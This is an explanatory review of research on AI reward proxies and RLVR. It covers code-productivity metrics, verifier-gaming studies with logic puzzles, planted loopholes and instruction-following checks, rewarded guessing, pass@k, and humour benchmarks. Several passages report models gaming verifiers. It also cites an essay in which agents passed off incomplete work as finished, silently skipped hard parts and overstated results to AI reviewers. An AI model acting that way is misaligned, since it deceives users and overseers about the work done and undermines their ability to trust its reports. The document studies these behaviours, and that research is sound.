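Judged by lines of code, these developers would seem to have become 17 times as productive. The paper attributes the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching products. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage, so more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other.

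For example, if code and review carry equal weight in a single stage and the amount of review stays fixed, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output proportional to (½c⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3), where c is the amount of code relative to before. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

If this explanation is right, releases would lag behind commits even if all the new code were excellent. The figures therefore show only that the volume of code is a poor measure of what reaches users, not that AI-written code is bad. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since one release may contain far more than another.

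Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has generally risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of them failed to attract even a modest audience. The data don't show whether the extra applications are poor or good ones are struggling to get noticed. They also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies.

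A company of that second kind provided a more direct example of Goodhart's law. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 a month, compared with 21.2 before the mandate.

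Engineers can meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but these engineers apparently didn't. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features roughly doubled, and those for bug fixes rose even more. The data do not show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

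It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues prefer a comparison of developers before and after they adopted the tools, which gives a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at about 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

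The larger change was in review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% before the mandate to 68% after it. The share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%, while reviews by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's target counted merged changes, but a merge no longer gave the same assurance as before.

The study found no sign that quality collapsed. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and in the two weeks after making an AI-written change, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But He and colleagues note that these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The study found real growth in the proxy but did not measure the value of the new code. The company was also unusually well suited to AI tools, with no limit on spending and many new projects. The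 gain in its older repositories was small and not statistically significant.

### Work that no test can check

Many engineering and research tasks have no test suite, and some of the evidence about how models perform on them comes from experienced users. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, draws on extensive work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It reports that the models often stopped before finishing large tasks, presented the work as complete and played down what was missing. When told to reproduce and extend a published experiment, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. It tended to skip difficult parts whose absence was hard to notice.

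Yet when the author asked whether it had followed the full instructions, the model typically answered at once that it had not. It seems to have had the relevant information and not used it, like the assistants that named a poet correctly and then went along with a user's mistake. The model may still have skipped the hard parts because it could not do them. The author concedes that in many of the examples it isn't clear which explanation applies.

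The author acknowledges other limits to this testimony. The author mostly ran agents unsupervised for long periods, on tasks near the limit of their ability, and expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. The author found Opus 4.6 noticeably better than 4.5, and some colleagues found OpenAI's Codex less prone to overselling but also less competent at loosely specified work. Anthropic's reports on the two Opus models had given the author a much more favourable impression than working with them did, a difference the author attributes partly to using them in unusual ways.

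Redwood Research's essay also gives a 70% chance that these problems will have greatly diminished within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they will have virtually disappeared. But it predicts that similar behaviour will persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it. If the problems greatly diminish on both kinds of work, ease of checking will look less important than it does now.

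### What could be causing the gap

The author guesses that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for leaving out parts where a failure would be obvious and not disclosing the omission. This fits the pattern of skipped work, but nobody can test it by observing models after training. None of the audits, reviews and field studies above trained a model, so they can't separate the effect of a test-based reward from the effects of weak prompting, poor tests or limited ability.

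In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model's incorrect programs became more tangled during training. This is weak evidence that rewarding passed tests makes code harder to maintain, because the experiment's limit on program length may have contributed to the tangling. A more convincing experiment would train two copies of one model, one rewarded only for passing tests and the other rewarded for quality as well. Maintainers would then review patches from both without knowing which copy wrote them.

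METR suggested in 2025 that LLM judges might be able to provide a reward for quality, and that if they can, the gap between tests and human review is less likely to be a lasting barrier. Its agent also made partial progress on documentation and other untested requirements. Performance on these might be improving as fast as performance on core functionality, but from a lower starting point.

In the Redwood Research author's experience, AI reviewers assessed straightforward work reasonably but sometimes accepted write-ups that claimed more than the agent had done, occasionally even when instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating. In some runs, the agent cheated, overstated its results and achieved less, yet its work looked better to the reviewer. Training a model on such a reviewer's scores would reward it for overstating its results.

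## Correct final answers and sound reasoning

An answer key for a mathematics problem checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number through bad reasoning earns full reward. Developers want a model that reasons validly, solves new problems and expresses uncertainty, but a model can raise its score without doing any of these.

### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

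In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the listed trains and accepts it if it gives every train the correct label.

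A response can also pass by listing each train's direction by name, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound", which is useless for any other train. To catch these responses, Helff and colleagues checked each response again after renaming the trains and cars but leaving their colours and other features unchanged. A real rule still works after the change, but a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

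Each model attempted each of 1,000 puzzles once. "Effort" in the table is how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts, 250 hardest | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
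| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano would score about 77% and GPT-5 about 50% on the first check alone, which reverses their true order. Some of the lists were also hard to spot. One list by GPT-5 looked like a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has any of several named cars.

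Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take shortcuts. None of the eight models they classed as trained without it took any, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo 3 models that were certainly trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts, while OLMo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13. The results therefore show an association between RLVR and shortcuts, with some exceptions.

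Their training experiment is much better evidence. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, each trained on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. In the first run, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renamed check levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the two scores stayed together throughout. Strictly, the first run is a case of overoptimisation, since performance on the target stalled instead of falling. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the reward, so the reward must have caused the gap.

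In another experiment, performance on the intended task did fall. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems after planting a loophole in the prompts. The reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. On problems without the loophole, the model's score peaked at 0.505, then dropped to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

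Deng and colleagues prevented most of this by first training briefly on clean, supervised examples. They recorded the main directions in which the weights moved and confined reinforcement learning to those directions. After two passes, the score without the loophole was still between 0.51 and 0.53. They call the study preliminary. The method also needs clean examples to start from, and these supply outside information that Moya and colleagues proved a verifier's own record can't provide.

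### Meeting the requirement and ignoring the request

Developers also use simple rules as verifiers. IFBench, a benchmark for instruction following, takes an ordinary request and adds a requirement that a program can check, such as a limit on how often any word may appear. The program checks only the added requirement.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to rate how well responses answered the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply to one request scored 9.33 out of 10. With an added requirement to include exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the requirement but scored 2.00. When a smaller model trained on such requirements was asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, it responded only with "config".

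To see whether RLVR contributes to this, Yoon and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 models just before and just after that stage of training. Afterwards, all three models met more of the requirements but gave worse answers. OLMo 3's RLVR stage also included other tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that the instruction-following reward caused the decline. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained Tülu 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3 on instruction following alone, with each Qwen3 size trained both with and without reasoning before the answer. On average, the share of prompts whose requirements the models met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

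Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the original model had already met the requirement, so training made those answers worse without improving compliance. On other prompts, some of the loss could come from obeying an awkward requirement. The trained models beat the originals in only 14 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks, which grade responses against written criteria.

A stronger KL penalty did not help much. When the penalty was large enough to preserve the quality of the smallest model's answers, training raised compliance only from 22.2% to 23.0%. Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, uses the probability that the original model assigns to the response when it sees the request without the requirement. For a reply such as "config", this probability is tiny. A response earns a bonus if its average probability per token lies between those of two reference responses from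 the original model, one generated with the requirement in the prompt and one without it, and earns nothing if it is above that range.

The upper limit is needed because likelihood is itself a proxy. When Yoon and colleagues simply added a bonus for likelier responses, the smallest model became repetitive. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With both limits, quality across the five configurations stayed at about its original level, at 4.59, and compliance rose to 34.6%. The gain in compliance was less than half the gain from the ordinary reward, though some of the ordinary gain came from responses like "config". Language models assigned all the quality scores, and human readers might disagree with them about which terse answers are useless.

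### Rewarding guesses

An answer key normally gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Kalai and co-authors (2025) argue that this kind of scoring encourages models to guess. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In general, with a penalty of c points, the chance has to be above c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a penalty of three points and 90% for a penalty of nine.

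The same arithmetic applies during training. Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts at a question, of which three are right, eight are wrong and five are "I don't know". Under ordinary scoring, a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, so the average is 0.19. Abstaining scores below average, just as a wrong answer does, so training makes it less likely. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the average falls to −0.31. Abstaining still scores zero, which is now above average, so training makes it more likely.

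In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted how often models declined to answer factual questions. They also measured calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 30% of the time has an error of 0.6. The calibration errors and accuracy figures below cover only questions that all the compared models of the same size attempted.

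| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, fine-tuned on reasoning examples | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, fine-tuned on reasoning examples | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
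| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The reasoning models almost never abstained, which fits the argument. In the Qwen models, though, nearly all of the drop in abstention had already appeared in the versions that had only supervised fine-tuning, a stage with no reward for guessing. The examples in that stage came from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RLVR, so the models may have copied a habit R1 had learned from that training, though the table can't confirm this. DeepSeek-R1 was also both more accurate and better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, so a model that abstains less is not necessarily less honest about its uncertainty. Tu and colleagues add that R1's accuracy on the extra questions it attempted was modest.

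Penalizing wrong answers can also hinder training. Early on, a model might solve a hard problem in one attempt out of ten. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, each attempt earns −0.8 on average, so the model would learn to decline the problem and would no longer produce the rare correct answers it could learn from. Tu and colleagues suggest rewarding correctness first and adding a reward for appropriate refusals only when accuracy stops rising or overconfidence grows, which would mostly prevent this.

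Developers must also choose the size of the penalty, which can't be determined from an answer key. Someone who wants ideas for a proof would accept suggestions that are right a fifth of the time, but someone asking about the dose of a medicine would not. A single penalty trains the model to use the same confidence threshold for both, unless the prompt states the penalty and the model learns to adjust to it. The model must also be able to tell its good guesses from its bad ones. If it is equally confident in every answer, a penalty can only make it answer everything or nothing. The calibration errors in the table suggest that this is an obstacle for the Qwen models, at least if their stated confidence reflects the confidence they could learn to act on.

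### Side effects and inflated gains

Tu and colleagues call such drawbacks the *RLVR tax*. Besides overconfidence, models may follow instructions less reliably over long responses, and their long written reasoning can expose them to attacks and leak private information. Most of the evidence for these further drawbacks comes from other groups' studies of particular models, and it doesn't show that every RLVR run has them.

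Unnecessary length is a problem even when the final answer is correct. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model without earlier supervised fine-tuning. The model's responses kept getting longer, even on easy questions that it already answered correctly at the first attempt. The training formula gave every token equal weight, so long responses counted for more. In tests on a smaller model, doubling the maximum response length nearly doubled the average length but barely improved the reward. An early formatting rule also didn't specify where a response had to end, and the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer until a stricter rule prevented it.

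Tu and colleagues also tested how much of RLVR's reported progress remains under more careful measurement. They re-ran published models with the same verifier, similar prompts and matched limits on sampling, and averaged 32 single attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9% and STILL-3-1.5B from 39.3% to 31.5%. Other scores held up or improved, with DAPO-Qwen-32B going from 50.0% to 51.6%. Polaris-7B had mixed results, losing six points on AIME 2024 but gaining nearly five on another competition set.

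Their explanation for STILL-3's drop, that the original developers averaged 64 attempts per problem, does not work because averaging more attempts makes a score less noisy but does not raise it on average. The cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the prompts or sampling settings. With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, and Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and sampling settings alone can move a score by three to five points. Since these comparisons cover only the trained models, they show that published scores are unreliable but not how much each model gained over its starting point.

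Some models may also have seen the problems before. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of a problem's text and checked whether they could still reach the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58.0% of MATH-500, an older set, and 0% of AIME 2025, which came out after the model. A Llama 3 model scored 2.8% and 0%. AIME problems are harder than most in MATH-500, so Qwen would probably have scored somewhat lower on them anyway. But it is hard to explain how Qwen solved more than half of the truncated MATH-500 problems, and so many more than Llama, unless it had seen many of them in training.

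Memorised problems matter when interpreting RLVR results because a reward can raise scores without teaching the model anything. Shao and co-authors (2025) found that Qwen mathematics models improved on benchmarks even when trained with *spurious rewards*, which favoured wrong answers or were assigned at random. Models from other families gained much less. Random rewards favour no answer over any other, so they cannot have taught the Qwen models any mathematics. The training more likely brought out something the models had already learned, such as a useful style of working or remembered solutions. A benchmark gain from RLVR is therefore more convincing if it appears in several model families and exceeds the gain from random rewards.

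### New ability or greater reliability

This raises the question of whether genuine rewards do anything more than bring out existing ability. Researchers usually approach it with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model before and after RLVR has the following chances of solving two problems in one attempt.

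| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve problem B, which the original model would almost certainly have solved at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. In one training run they tracked, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1%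 to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve almost every AIME 2024 problem that the RLVR-trained model could, and that it gave the trained model's responses a high probability. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, however, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, while learning from a stronger model can add new ones.

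Reduced variety in the trained model's responses can't fully explain its lower pass@k. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling random enough that its responses were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k rose slightly but stayed below the base model's.

#### Did the base models only guess?

With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 64% of the problems by this measure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the final answer was correct and an LLM judge found the reasoning correct too. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version.

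The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had reported. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was much smaller on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another competition set, and there was none on Minerva. Luck matters less in programming, where a response has to pass every test. Another RLVR-trained model beat the model it was trained from on ordinary pass@k on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems.

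Yue and colleagues had anticipated lucky guesses and read some of the solutions themselves. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the counts were five of six and four of six. The AIME samples are too small to rule out many lucky answers. The LLM judge checked far more solutions, but it may sometimes have rated the trained model's reasoning as better because the writing was tidier. Wen, Liu and colleagues checked some disputed cases by hand and agreed that the errors the judge had found were real.

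#### When training widens the range

A model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so it learns least from the problems that would extend its range. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before each round of reinforcement learning, they picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or had just failed to solve in 256 attempts, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to them. They then matched the difficulty of the training problems to the model's current ability.

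After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The models could therefore learn to solve more problems than they did with ordinary RLVR. Because the improvement depended on a teacher, it does not show that a verifier alone would have been enough.

Longer training might also help. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for an unusually long time with a KL penalty and periodic resets. It reported solutions that sampling from the base model did not produce, mostly on tasks where the base model had done badly. In *Ring-Zero*'s trillion-parameter model, however, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. *Ring-Zero* describes the early phase as the discovery of reasoning patterns dormant since pretraining. That discovery could equally be called elicitation,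 since a rise in pass@1024 could reflect either a new ability or an existing one that had needed more than 1,024 attempts to appear.

Average pass@k also stays the same when a model learns to solve ten new problems and loses the ability to solve ten old ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model could solve and the trained model could not. Most of the advantage of the paper's own method came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

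Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, use such gains and losses to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They began with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because they could control everything it had learned. They first trained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then trained it again with a reward of 1 for naming the right digit. When this second stage used mainly common digits, or all digits equally, pass@k fell. When it used mainly rare digits, pass@k rose at first and then fell as the network forgot the common ones. A network that skipped the first stage lost no coverage, so the losses depended on what the network had learned earlier.

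Their results for language models are similar. When training mixed easy and hard problems, the model improved most on the easy ones. Training on hard problems raised the average score only a little but did the most to extend the range of problems the model could solve. Long training on hard problems also made the model forget easier ones. If this is right, RLVR should widen the range of problems a model can solve on unfamiliar tasks, where it has little to forget. In mathematics, which most models already know well, forgetting can cancel the gains.

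Nguyen and colleagues also found that RLVR left the models' internal features almost unchanged. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model gives, but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. Both results fit the view that ordinary RLVR mainly makes existing ability more reliable. They do not rule out new abilities, because a model could learn to solve a new problem by combining features it already has.

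## Explaining, ranking and writing jokes

No answer key can settle whether a joke is funny, as one can for a mathematics problem. How much this matters depends on the task. Explaining a joke means finding the pun or reference it depends on, and people who get the joke can usually agree about that. Which of two jokes is funnier depends on the audience, but the audience's votes can be used as the answer. A new joke has no votes until people read it. Models explain jokes well and predict an audience's choices with mixed success. In two experiments that trained models to write humour for an automatic reward, the reward rose, but neither experiment showed that people found the results funnier.

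### Explaining a cartoon

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced HumorBench, which tests how well models explain the jokes in about 300 captioned cartoons. The cartoons come from Cartoonstock.com and from finalists in the New Yorker's weekly contest, in which readers suggest captions for a cartoon. Most benchmarks of this kind draw on that contest. The model reads the caption and a description of the cartoon, then explains the joke in under 200 words. Annotators had already broken the jokes into 499 *elements*, facts that any correct explanation must mention, with one to three per joke.

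In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." An LLM judge, GPT-4o, passes or fails an explanation of the joke on each of two elements. The first is that people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and the second is that "weasel" also has its literal meaning here.

The elements leave out funniness by design, which makes the answers much easier to check. Narad and colleagues also revised the elements to make the judge's scores more consistent. They started with 655, had the judge grade sample explanations ten times each, and rewrote or dropped elements on which its verdicts often conflicted. This may have removed parts of jokes that are hard to put into words. A former chief cartoon editor of the New Yorker reviewed 30 annotations and found them all fair.

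OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 87.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each scored about 80%. All four models are from the first half of 2025, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

Narad and colleagues also compared the judge with 300 human verdicts, and it agreed with 92% of them. It passed 14.8% of the explanations that people had failed, and failed 6.5% of those that people had passed. The researchers therefore call the judge lenient and treat the benchmark scores as upper bounds. But people had passed most of the explanations, so these rates imply about 8 wrong passes and 16 wrong fails. At those rates, the judge would underrate any model that covers more than about 69% of the elements, and o3's true score would be about 92%. This correction is rough because people had failed only about 54 of the explanations, and none of the 300 came from o3.

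The 100 elements that models missed most often form a harder subset, on which o3 scored about 60%. The models did badly here partly because the elements were selected using these same models' misses. In one cartoon, an elf at a laptop says, "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." No model recognised that Santa was a boss making an advance to an employee. Puns were slightly less common in the hard subset than in the full set.

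#### Does training on mathematics help?

DeepSeek R1 has the same 671-billion-parameter architecture as DeepSeek V3 but had additional training in reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 72.2%. Some of R1's training covered subjects such as reading comprehension, so the comparison does not show whether technical problems alone would have helped. R1-Zero is a better test because its reasoning training used only problems in science, mathematics and related subjects. It clearly outscored V3 and nearly matched R1. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, whose reasoning training used only mathematics and code, also did better than its base model.

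These results suggest that training on verifiable tasks transfers to a task whose reward the models had never trained on. But part of the gain may have other explanations. Reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer, which can help without further training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 80.4% to 83.6% when Narad and colleagues allowed it 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Larger allowances lowered Claude's score but generally raised those of OpenAI's reasoning models and Qwen Plus.

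R1-Zero and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus also included their reasoning in the text that the judge read. Narad and colleagues kept only the last 1,000 tokens of each response, still far more than the prompt's 200-word limit. The judge was instructed not to penalise extra detail, so a long response had more chances to mention the right element.

HumorBench scores also rise with scores on other benchmarks. The strongest correlation, 0.943, is with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. This figure excludes OpenAI's reasoning models because some had trained on the puzzles. The published significance level implies that only six models remained. With six models, a correlation of 0.943 means that the two rankings were nearly identical. But models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, so the correlation is weak evidence that puzzles and jokes need the same skill.

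### Choosing the funnier caption

The New Yorker caption contest also provides data on what people find funny, because readers rate the captions. Hessel and co-authors (2023) used the contest to test whether models could match captions to cartoons, choose the funnier of two captions and explain jokes. Zhang and co-authors (2024) assembled 250 million ratings and found that models' rankings differed systematically from people's. Zhou and co-authors (2025) argued that aligning a model slightly with human preferences could bring its rankings to expert level. If so, those models could already interpret the captions well enough and mainly lacked information about readers' taste.

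Zhou's group also made two harder sets of caption pairs. One matches a caption from the top ten with one ranked around 1,000th. The other matches captions ranked 30–39 with captions ranked 300–309; both captions in these pairs are competent, and the difference is mostly a matter of taste.

Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, trained models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters to choose captions from the cartoon images themselves. They first trained the models on discussions and guides by caption writers, then on step-by-step analyses of what is odd about the picture and whether each caption makes sense of it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the models for choosing the right caption, which in the ranking task was the one the crowd had preferred.

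The largest model picked the crowd's favourite in 76.1% of ranking pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than non-expert people and all the other multimodal models tested. The researchers used reader votes as an answer key, so they could train on a matter of taste much as they would on mathematics. But a high score shows only that the model can predict these readers' votes.

An LLM judge could also give a correct choice a bonus, based on how well the reasoning drew on the picture and how well it was written. Vural and colleagues defend this judge by noting that over 70% of the answers it marked highly were correct. That is weak support without the accuracy of the answers it gave low marks, particularly since the finished 72-billion-parameter model ranked correctly about 76% of the time overall.

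#### Ten cards and one player's choice

Models did much worse at predicting the choices of individual players in Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which people fill a blank in a sentence with the funniest card available. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used 4,947 rounds from an online version. In each round, one player had chosen from ten cards. Five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) made the same choice twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

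The models matched the player's choice 13–18% of the time. Random choice would match 10%, and always picking the card most popular with players overall would match 19.1%. A statistical model trained on players' choices matched only 19.8%.

It is unclear how much better any judge could do, because only one person judged each round. If a quarter of players would pick the most popular card in a typical round, a judge that always chose that card would match a random player only 25% of the time. The 18% is therefore not comparable with the 76% on caption pairs, which have two options and an answer decided by many voters.

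Fettach and colleagues find the models' agreement with each other more striking than their low agreement with people. Pairs of models chose the same card in 21–45% of rounds. But two judges that always picked the audience's favourite card would always agree with each other while matching individual players only a quarter of the time, so the models' agreement does not in itself show that they have their own sense of humour.

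Other findings are better evidence of a difference in taste. Four of the models chose cards about bodily functions in 31–40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people, and all five chose political and social topics about half as often as people did. Some of the agreement had nothing to do with humour. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list, and Grok favoured the last. For Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, a simple formula predicted more than a third of choices from a card's topic and position alone, without the sentence the card had to complete.

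### One target for each audience

Even a perfect prediction of one audience's taste may not apply to another. In *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) compared human judgements of jokes from three sources: Reddit votes, assessors hired through Scale AI, and visitors to a website called Humor Arena. A language model compared each pair of jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. A simple statistical model then learned from human choices how much weight to give each feature.

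The table shows how often these preference models agreed with people, either on the dataset they had learned from or on another.

| Learned from | Reddit | Scale AI | Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Training on Reddit data was almost useless for predicting preferences elsewhere, although training on the preferences of Scale AI's assessors worked fairly well on Reddit. Tikhonov and Ivanov suggest that some preferences, such as a liking for clear punchlines, are widely shared and others belong to particular communities. The datasets also contain different kinds of jokes, so differences between audiences may not explain all of the drop in accuracy. Reddit votes depend partly on when a post appeared and how many people saw it.

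When asked directly which of two jokes was better, a language model agreed with people on only 41%, 32% and 37% of pairs. These figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because ties or unusable answers counted as errors, so they may understate the model's judgement. Still, a language model's descriptions of jokes became much more useful when human choices determined how to interpret them.

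Fettach and colleagues tested whether the models matched some groups of players better than others, grouping players by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. They found no sign of large differences between the groups, but with only 824 identified players, they could have missed smaller ones.

Pooling votes from audiences with different tastes can leave some readers with jokes they like less. Suppose 60% of readers prefer dry jokes to silly ones nine times out of ten, and the other 40% prefer silly ones four times out of five. A reward based on everyone's votes favours dry jokes, and a policy trained on it might write nothing else. Readers would then get the kind they prefer 62% of the time. A policy given each reader's group could raise this to 86%.

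Developers could train a separate reward model for each group, but they would first have to know which groups to separate. For the competition *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 annotators rate each of 10,000 texts. Competing teams found it harder to predict which texts would divide the annotators than to detect humour.

### A judge with a taste for the absurd

In 2025 a blogger trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes that GPT-4.1 would rate highly. Larson (2026) cites this informal experiment in *Comedic Fool's Gold* as a precedent for more controlled work. The first version of the reward was GPT-4.1's rating of how funny each joke was on a scale from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept returning old jokes. According to Tikhonov and Ivanov, ChatGPT had also recycled jokes in a 2023 study, where more than 90% of the 1,008 jokes it wrote were repetitions of the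 same 25.

The blogger then gave GPT-4.1 a longer set of criteria that rewarded originality. The scores rose steadily, and the jokes became absurd. Qwen also learned to add a "bonus joke" at the end. One response brought in a tiny alien spaceship, and GPT-4.1 scored it 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 out of 10 for originality.

A third version rewarded funniness and asked the judge to consider originality. Scores rose again, this time for jokes about the devil cheating people. The blogger then resumed training from an earlier checkpoint to see what else it might produce. After several more hours, the model wrote a joke that the blogger did not find funny, which began with a cat and a laser pointer and went on to include wizardry, mice forming a union and a portal to a world of snacks.

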